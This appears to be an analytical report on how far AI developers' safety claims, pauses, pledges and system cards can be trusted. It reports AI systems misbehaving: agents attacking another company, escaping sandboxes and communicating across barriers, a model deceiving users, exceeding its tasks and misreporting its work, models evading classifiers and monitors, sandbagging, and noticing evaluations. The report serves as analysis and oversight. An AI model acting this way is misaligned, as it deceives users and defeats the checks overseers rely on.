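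Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the public considers every value equally likely. The company wants people to think the model is 0.1 more dangerous than it is, because danger suggests power. If it announced an exact figure, people would assume it had exaggerated. But it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. People who hear "above" will guess 0.65, the middle of that range, and those who hear "below" will guess 0.15. A company whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants them to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. Companies on either side of 0.3 do best by telling the truth. The warning "this model is dangerous" therefore rules out only the safest 30 percent of models. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, its warnings would convey no information.

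Few corporate statements are pure cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) places cheap talk at one end of a range and, at the other, situations where people can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A blog post promising to take safety seriously is close to cheap talk. A claim to have stopped a particular training run on a particular date is further from it, because many employees would know if it were false.

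Actions can be more convincing than words. Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with an example in which employers can't tell which applicants are more productive. They pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a less productive person 1 and a more productive person 0.5. If employers require 1.5 units, a less productive person would have to pay 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they don't get the education. A more productive person pays only 0.75, so they do. Employers can then tell who is more productive, even if the education taught nobody anything useful.

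Spence's signal works because it is harder for one group to send than for the other, and being hard to send would not be enough on its own. Delaying an AI release loses a careful company and an insincere one the same revenue, but the careful company also values the smaller chance of causing harm. If a reputation for caution is worth $200 million in extra business, a company that only wants the reputation will delay when the delay costs $50 million but not when it costs $500 million.

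The Georgetown University research centre CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal in AI. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money into an upfront investment such as a testing facility. It can take on instalment costs, which it has to keep paying. Or it can accept a cost that it may later recover, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

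### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A company postpones a model, and a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that caution is the main reason. The company then says it is acting for safety. The reader thinks the company would say this with probability 0.9 if caution were the main reason and 0.6 if not, since a safety explanation sounds good either way. The reader then learns that the company gave up a lot of revenue, which the reader thinks a company would do with probability 0.5 if caution were the main reason and 0.1 if not.

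odds after both signs = (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 7.5

The statement alone makes the odds 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. The lost revenue raises them to 7.5 to 1, or about 88 percent.

This assumes that the two signs are independent for any given motive, which may not be true. If every company that accepts an expensive delay also calls it a safety measure, the statement provides no evidence beyond the delay itself, and the estimate should be about 83 percent.

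A hidden commercial reason would lower the estimate more. Suppose the company was short of computing power and could not have served many customers. It might then have postponed the model with probability 0.4 even if caution played little part in the decision. The last ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and the estimate from 88 percent to 65 percent. If the commercial reason made the delay just as likely as caution would have, the estimate would stay at 60 percent, however much revenue the company appeared to lose.

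### GPT-2 and the first Claude

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

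OpenAI sold no products in 2019, so the delay cost it almost no revenue. It did lose some goodwill among researchers, who could not check its results. Some accused it of seeking headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. The decision did produce such headlines, and in March OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money. On the other hand, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and spent nine months working with outside researchers on how people might misuse the model, which publicity alone would not have required.

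In August 2019, two computer science graduates built a similar model with about $50,000 of computing power, so withholding GPT-2 could not have delayed such models for long. GPT-2 seems to have done little damage, though people later used stronger models for most of the things OpenAI had feared. This suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but it may still have been sincere.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research. It later said it had not wanted to speed up a race between developers, and it released Claude in March 2023. In a study, CSET counted the delay as a costly signal and compared it favourably with the launch of ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was then on OpenAI's board, and the New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to her about the study.

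In hindsight, Anthropic gave up the chance to own the industry's most famous product when it held Claude back. But a sacrifice is evidence of a company's motives only if the company expected to make it. OpenAI's own staff had expected a modest launch, and Anthropic had no better reason to foresee ChatGPT's success. Anthropic was also a young company without the staff or computing power to serve a mass market. The best evidence for caution is that Anthropic didn't publicize its decision at the time, as a company would have done if it wanted to advertise its restraint.

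### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that the company published a 244-page system card on 7 April 2026 for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme intended to give defenders a head start on attackers.

Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, but the public can't tell how much those sales were worth. The announcement was also excellent publicity, because banks and software companies learned from it that Anthropic had a model they needed to worry about. Large models are expensive to run, so a developer short of chips might have restricted Mythos Preview anyway, and could have charged a few rich customers more than the public would pay. To rule this out, outsiders would need to know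 how much spare computing power Anthropic had in April and what it expected to earn from a wider release.

There is better evidence that the danger was real. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Those figures come from Anthropic, but the US government also took the danger seriously. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Officials had no stake in Anthropic's sales, though they may have relied partly on what the company told them.

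Anthropic had also predicted that other developers would soon have similar abilities. Four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra's abilities reached its highest level of danger. The prediction held up, which makes the stated reason for Project Glasswing more credible. Anthropic may still have had commercial reasons as well, and because it released Fable 5 after only two months, it gave up less revenue than it would have under a permanent ban.

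### OpenAI's two training pauses

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. It said on 18 August that it needed time to improve its monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended). It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra in early September.

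OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that work on customer products continued throughout. Experts told her that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company that had raised $122 billion in March. The new monitoring is a more serious commitment because OpenAI will have to pay for roughly 20 percent more computing power on the monitored work for as long as the monitoring continues.

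Brockman said in November that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap. If so, the company gave up a good deal of product development. Outsiders have only Brockman's word for the figure. He gave it two days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to contain its experimental systems, an allegation the company disputes.

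The lawsuit also points to the best rival explanation for the pause. A company whose agents had just broken into someone else's systems would need to secure its own systems regardless of its views on safety, because a second attack could bring more lawsuits and drive away customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

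Still, OpenAI had to decide that the rule applied. It did so on 7 August, when it could not yet rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed it. A company looking for an excuse to continue could have spent those weeks saying that the evidence was incomplete. The decision is therefore some evidence of caution, and better evidence that the framework has some effect on what OpenAI does.

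OpenAI's critics have reason to ask how much the pause changed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) studies how AI companies signal good intentions, including how easily a company could send a signal without doing what it implies. A training pause is fairly easy to exaggerate. Employees would notice if no pause happened, but outsiders can't tell whether the largest run was ready to start in early August or would have waited anyway.

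The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted research environments. They succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the company's own setup. The agents reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart.

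This is good evidence that the pause had a real purpose, since without it OpenAI would have been training powerful models behind defences that such models could get through. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a pilot review earlier in the year by the third-party evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

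OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For those three weeks, people could have given the company credit for a pause that had already ended. OpenAI could easily have prevented this by giving an end date or promising to announce the end promptly.

Anthropic paused some of its own work the same summer. The training delay described in its IPO filing is believable, since investors could sue over an invented one, but outsiders don't know what it cost. Preparing to sell shares gave Anthropic an unusually strong reason to avoid an accident, and it also made a delay useful to tell investors about.

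### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its task without asking.

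Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and that Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits. Customers pay for agents that finish the work, so OpenAI was withholding something they wanted. It did so a day before its annual developer conference, where a stronger model would have been useful to show.

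The loss was smaller than it looks, however. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. Customers could still buy those models, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue GPT-6.1 would have brought in. It also plans to keep refining the underlying model, so it may recover much of what it spent.

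A more basic difficulty is that an agent that misreports its work and uses outside tools without permission is a bad product as well as a risk. A business that gave such an agent access to its accounts might cancel its contract after the first mistake, or sue. Even a company that cared only about sales might have shelved GPT-6.1, especially after OpenAI's difficult summer.

Publishing the test results would help outsiders tell these explanations apart. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that nobody named them. Without the names and scores, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether models that OpenAI did release would have passed the same tests. If several of those released models would have failed, OpenAI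 raised its standards in September to its own disadvantage, which would be stronger evidence of caution than anything it has said about the decision.

### When a company drops a pledge

Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 with a promise to pause training if its models became more capable than the company could safely control. It dropped that promise in February 2026. In the revised policy, as quoted by Axios, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

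The argument is coherent, since if only the careful developers stop, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones lose the revenue and models they need for safety research. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 the competition was closer, and Anthropic had far more revenue to lose. Either change could explain the new policy, but Anthropic cites only the danger from rivals in its published reasoning.

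Critics objected on different grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also argues, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that the policy had always concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected present harms such as fraud and ordinary chatbot errors. She saw little value in the pledge, but the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute valued it highly and urged Anthropic to restore it. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges, and complained of a "moving goalpost". They still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+.

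A pledge to pause binds a developer only if breaking it would hurt the developer. Investors seem not to have minded when Anthropic revised its pledge, since the company's valuation reached $965 billion three months later. The next pledge of this kind, from any developer, therefore deserves less weight unless breaking it carries a penalty, such as one under a contract or a law. In Anthropic's favour, it revised the policy openly. If it no longer intended to pause alone, saying so was more honest than leaving the promise on its website until it had to break it.

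OpenAI's record shows that pledges can also understate what a company will do. The Institute's researchers, whose evidence ended on 3 June, observed that companies would endorse a pause only if their main rivals stopped too, and that none had committed to going first. In August, OpenAI paused some training on its own. Altman said the field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. OpenAI still released Astra within weeks, which suggests that a leading developer can manage a short pause on its own. It doesn't show whether one could manage a six-month pause, which is closer to what Anthropic's original pledge might have required.

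### OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Altman told a New York Times conference that the AI race needed more caution and that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe. OpenAI had already ruled out selling shares to the public that year, citing safety. The contrast with Anthropic flattered OpenAI, but the decision dated from at least September, when Altman told Fortune that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment" to list (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

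That is a sensible reason, because a company that halts training for two weeks answers to fewer people if its shares aren't publicly traded. But OpenAI had been moving towards delaying its listing for months, for other reasons. When it announced in June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, it said a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. Later that month the New York Times reported that it was leaning towards 2027, largely because SpaceX's shares had jumped after their debut and then tumbled.

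In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, but left open an earlier listing if business went especially well. Altman ruled that out in September, so safety may have turned a preference into a decision. But OpenAI would probably have waited anyway, and with that much money, waiting did it little harm. Altman's safety explanation would deserve much more weight if OpenAI had been short of cash when it refused to list.

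## What does a system card say, and how can an outsider read one?

Most frontier models go on sale, and the developer makes its public case for releasing them in a system card. The company that hopes to sell the model also writes the card, chooses most of the tests and decides which results to publish. Even so, a card is usually the most detailed account of a new model that outsiders get, and it often contains admissions missing from the launch announcement.

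### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed that every trained model should come with a page or two stating what it was for, how well it worked and for whom it worked badly. One of their examples was a program that detected smiles in photographs. By breaking down its errors by age and sex, they found a problem that only a single accuracy figure would have hidden, which was that the program too often labelled older men as smiling when they were not.

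A short card suits a program with one job, but a chatbot has no fixed list of uses, and its behaviour depends partly on the filters, instructions and monitoring around it. Developers therefore began to write about the whole system. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) took about 60 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July 2026, has a contents list with entries past page 190. People still confuse the terms "model card" and "system card", and a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changed the first to the second on page 13.

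The subject has also changed. Mitchell's group mainly wanted to protect people a model might serve badly. Anthropic still tests for bias, but the Opus 5 card devotes about seven pages to bias, political balance and elections combined, and about a hundred to whether the model is dangerous and whether it behaves as intended.

Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests of Opus 5, and outside testers ran the rest. An outside tester may also write part of a card. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Nobody outside the company has to approve the card as a whole. Inside Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination about risk, but in the Opus 5 card the company introduces its conclusion on new biological weapons with only "We have determined", so readers can't tell who "we" are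 or whether they all agreed.

### The usual parts

The statement of intended use was central to Mitchell's model card. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic mostly refers readers to its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses and sets conditions on risky ones.

The longest chapter is 43 pages of tests of general capability, such as coding, mathematics and office work. Customers will want these pages, but a reader worried about safety can skip most of them, because Anthropic puts its tests of dangerous abilities elsewhere, with the thresholds they help to decide.

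The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

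The safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers (programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights.

The alignment chapter includes what Anthropic found by monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5. The model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue goals of its own.

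Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, appear in the system card's chapters on cybersecurity and alignment. There is no separate chapter on outside testing.

The contents list also has no chapter on the decision to release. Anthropic gives a series of separate findings, for instance that the model does not cross a certain threshold or that it adds little to a certain risk. Readers have to work out for themselves how these findings led to the release.

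### Seven questions

A reader with an hour to spare should start with the executive summary, the conclusions on each threshold, any passage on limitations, and the list of corrections. These questions will bring out most of what matters:

1. Which exact model did the company test, and with which settings? Developers test early copies, versions without safeguards and the finished product, and the results can differ widely.
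2. What does the company claim? "The risk is low" and "the risk is low while our filters work" are different claims.
3. What evidence does it show? A score with a description of the test is worth more than a summary of what staff thought.
4. What result would have stopped the release? If no result could have stopped it, the test had no influence on the decision.
5. Who made the judgement, and could anyone outside the company disagree in print?
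6. What did nobody test?
7. What has changed since the last card? The model, the tests and the wording can all change separately.

### Trying them on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) answers some of the questions well and others hardly at all.

For Opus 5, Anthropic stated that it had tested the final version with safeguards unless it specified otherwise. The Opus 5.5 card describes important exceptions. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, it left off the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. Without them, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. For a test in which the model planned a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety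 training.

Customers get neither of these versions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, but the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will see.

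Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the Opus 5 card, the company admitted that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1. It treated Opus 5 as having done so because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones it had already placed in that category. The CB-1 finding is therefore mainly a decision to apply safeguards, while the CB-2 finding depends more on test results. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did no better on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model.

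This is reasoning by comparison, which Anthropic uses often. Opus 5 had also stayed below CB-2 partly because the company judged it weaker than Mythos 5 in this field. The method saves work and makes sense if the earlier judgement was sound, but small differences between successive models can add up. If each of ten models were 5 percent more capable than the one before, the last would be about 55 percent more capable than the first.

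Price can matter as well. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepts comparing that model with Mythos, provided someone has confirmed that its lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. They might, because a person with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts with a model that costs half as much.

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card is weakest on what would have stopped the release. Crossing a threshold would not necessarily have stopped it, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 while treating it as a CB-1 model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that once the right safeguards are in place, determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less, so it may discuss the question in less detail.

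Anthropic comes closer to a clear test on AI research. It says its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, but outsiders can't see most of what goes into those measures. Anthropic relied partly on staff impressions for Mythos Preview, and Mowshowitz complained that it was still relying on "vibes" for Opus 5. When the company published its card for Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) what number would have triggered the threshold.

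Anthropic made the judgement itself, and adds that outside testing of AI research ability "produced findings consistent with this determination". According to METR's summary of its testing, it had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement, and tested the model's abilities on five tasks. It looked at whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold, and did not assess its alignment. The phrase "consistent with" is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that METR confirmed Anthropic's judgement.

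Anthropic also acknowledges that current tests can't find every failure before release. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company admits the model often seems to suspect it is being tested. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says the company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests. These additions are welcome, but they make it harder to compare the new results with those for older models.

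According to its system card, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in some ways and worse in others. In one evaluation, it tried to get around the limits on it about 85 percent less often, and Anthropic said that the attempts were all minor and that the model reported each one itself. It also improved in long conversations about biological weapons. But it did worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and it gave slightly more harmful answers to single requests, mainly about illegal drugs. The safety summary near the top of the launch announcement includes the improvement in staying within limits but leaves out these declines, which readers can find in the card.

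### From "very low" to "low"

In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low". In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" in the Opus 5.5 card. These ratings don't necessarily mean that the newer Opus is more dangerous.

The rating changed before Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic lowered it to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explaining that disclosures about recent incidents had made the company less certain. In the Opus 5.5 card, it says its overall assessment "remains" low. Someone who compared only the two Opus cards would wrongly attribute the change to Opus 5.5.

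Uncertainty can raise an estimate of risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is 90 percent sure the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Its overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

or about 1 in 5,300. Then an incident shows that its monitoring missed something, and it now gives the worse possibility a 30 percent chance:

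0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.00037

The estimate has almost doubled, to about 1 in 2,700, though nobody has touched the model.

The two ratings may also cover different things. Anthropic based its July rating mainly on a comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5. The September rating refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), and these reports assess all of the company's models together. Total risk can rise because a company has more models doing more work, even if each new model behaves better than the last.

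Anthropic doesn't seem to have used "low" and "very low" consistently, either. According to an unofficial copy of its June card for Fable 5, Anthropic called the alignment risk "low", but in July it wrote that it had assessed the same model's risk as "very low". The two passages may refer to slightly different risks.

A label can also stay the same while the risk changes. In February, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic again used "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, but said the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic gives no number for "low" or "very low" in the summaries of the two Opus cards, so the label could stay the same even if the risk doubled, or change after only a slight change in risk.

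The move to "low" is good evidence that Anthropic became less confident over the summer and was willing to say so, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. To see the basis for "low", a reader has to turn to the August Risk Report, where the company bases its argument on eight main claims.

One of these claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, two of which use only the phrase "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. If models behaved well whenever they suspected they were being tested, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones could both mislead it. The company lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested,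 among the limitations of its argument.

The report also covers events only up to 15 July, more than two months before Opus 5.5 went on sale, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) and a full system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It called Astra its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A reader who sees "Critical" in OpenAI's documents and "low" in the other company's might think OpenAI had released a far more dangerous model.

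But the two ratings measure different things. OpenAI's level describes what Astra could do with the right tools and access, ignoring safeguards. Anthropic's rating is its estimate of how likely a catastrophe is with safeguards in place, and it concerns misaligned models rather than cyberattacks. The same model could therefore be "Critical" by OpenAI's measure and "low" by Anthropic's.

Their treatments of cybersecurity also differ. In the overview, OpenAI says a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under its framework, this is one of two ways to reach that level. In the 2025 version, the other was planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

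Anthropic reports its cyber tests separately from its thresholds. It says Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, and it reports no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. It gives no level that corresponds to OpenAI's Critical, so readers can't conclude that Astra is the better hacker. Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting unknown flaws sounds much like OpenAI's definition of Critical, but Anthropic had no such level to assign.

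Even the levels that look most alike differ. OpenAI's High level for biology, in the 2025 version of its framework, resembles CB-1 because both concern help for people with basic training to make known weapons. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's definition of CB-1 in the Opus 5 card includes no such baseline. A model that adds little to what people can find online today might therefore meet one definition but not the other. To compare two companies' models, a reader needs results from the same test, run by the same people with the same settings.

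#### Better than the last one

OpenAI's overview mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company uses the word "significantly" six times but gives a figure for only one comparison. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but without Sol's rate, readers can't work out how often Astra was flagged. And if people gave Astra twice as many tasks as Sol, the number of incidents would be about the same.

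The most informative point in the overview is bad news. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being caught.

This affects how to read the figure for flags, to the extent that the flagging system relies on the model's reasoning. A model can receive half as many flags because it misbehaves half as often, or because the monitor detects half as much of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that its wider tests show Astra breaking security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is a reasonable argument that Astra does behave better, but a reader would still want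 to know how many of the 54,000 tasks a person had checked without relying on the monitor.

OpenAI deserves credit for putting this bad news in a short document that many more people will read than the full card. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that earlier model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". But a worrying sentence is easier to overlook on page 113 of a long card than in a list of seven points.

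### Corrections after publication

Companies edit their cards after releasing a model. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the full card for Astra that it had updated some alignment tests, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later, it added another appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and that the card had not covered at launch.

Most corrections are trivial. In February, Anthropic changed one of Opus 4.6's scores from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. In the same update, it changed "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", to match the wording of an earlier commitment. The added word could exclude a model that is better than Opus 4.5 but behind the newest ones.

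Another correction concerned a model's training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the only puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a collection of reasoning puzzles, used in training were those in the public training set. Anthropic later said that it had also used the public test set. The scores in the card came from a separate set that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on, so the mistake didn't invalidate them. But anyone relying on the first version would have underestimated how much practice the model had had.

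Anthropic also revised its description of some of Fable 5's safeguards after publishing that card. Anyone quoting a card should therefore note its date, and it helps journalists to save a copy on the day it is published. Definitions can change too. The August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, so the same label in two cards may not refer to the same test.

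### Stock phrases

"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence was too weak to show that a model lacked an ability, not that the model has it. OpenAI used the phrase about Astra's cyber abilities in August, relying on a few days of tests and advice from experts. The phrase can cover anything from a remote possibility to near certainty. It is most useful when a company treats the doubt as a reason to add protections, since a rule that required proof of the ability first would reward companies for testing too little.

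System cards often describe a risk classification as a precaution. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. Anthropic says that it has "conservatively treated" models as having CB-1 capabilities. Both companies accept the safeguards without conceding that the model is dangerous. This is prudent, but it can also let a company avoid finding out whether the model is dangerous. Readers can credit the safeguards without treating the label as a test result.

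"With safeguards", like "given our current mitigations", makes a claim conditional on the safeguards working. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 uses the second phrase when it says that risks remain low. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse a model each year and its filters stop 99 percent of them, so ten get through. If someone publishes a trick that reduces the filters' success rate to 90 percent, 100 get through, even though the model hasn't changed. A reader who sees either phrase should check the results on how well the safeguards resist attack, and whether the company promises to reassess the risk if they fail.

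When a developer writes "We have not found evidence of" a problem, the strength of the claim depends on how hard anyone looked. For example, Anthropic says that it has not found evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Finding none would mean much more after a thousand hours of skilled attacks than after ten, so a reader needs to know how much effort went into the search.

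### What a card reveals about motive

A system card is a company's justification for releasing a model, so it is better evidence of what the company thinks will persuade people than of why it acted. The Opus 5 card's table of contents lists nothing on alternatives to a full release, such as waiting another month or starting with a few customers. It also lists nothing on staff who disagreed or on who chose the launch date. Outsiders learned about the rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024 from employees who spoke to a newspaper.

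Still, companies sometimes reveal a trade-off. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose what it calls a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works to stop its filters from blocking harmless requests. The company knowingly annoyed some paying customers to make attacks harder, which suggests that sales were not its only concern. The word "temporarily" shows that it would like to stop annoying them, but that is little evidence of which concern matters more, because a company that cared only about safety would also want fewer false alarms.

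Readers can learn more about objections from Anthropic's AI models than about objections from its staff. The company lets Claude review parts of its assessments. Mowshowitz reports in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that three instances of Mythos 5.1 objected to a paragraph in the draft section on the model's welfare. In that paragraph, Anthropic argued that Claude's worry about the company shaping Claude's self-reports was not evidence that it had done so. Anthropic recorded the objection and kept the claim in the next card.

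Printing a model's objection next to the claim it disputes is a good practice, though it is hard to know how much weight the objection deserves. Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same for the strongest objection a staff member raised before a release, without naming the person. They could also state when managers scheduled the launch and the main alternative they rejected. This would take less than a page and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

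## How much do companies leave out?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long accounts of their new models, but many developers publish much less, and some publish nothing about safety. Several groups of researchers now score developers on how much they disclose. These scores don't measure whether the disclosures are true or whether the models are safe, so a high score shouldn't reassure anyone about either.

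### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can be the basis for many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. The questions cover how the company built the model, what the model can do, what risks it carries, and what happens after release.

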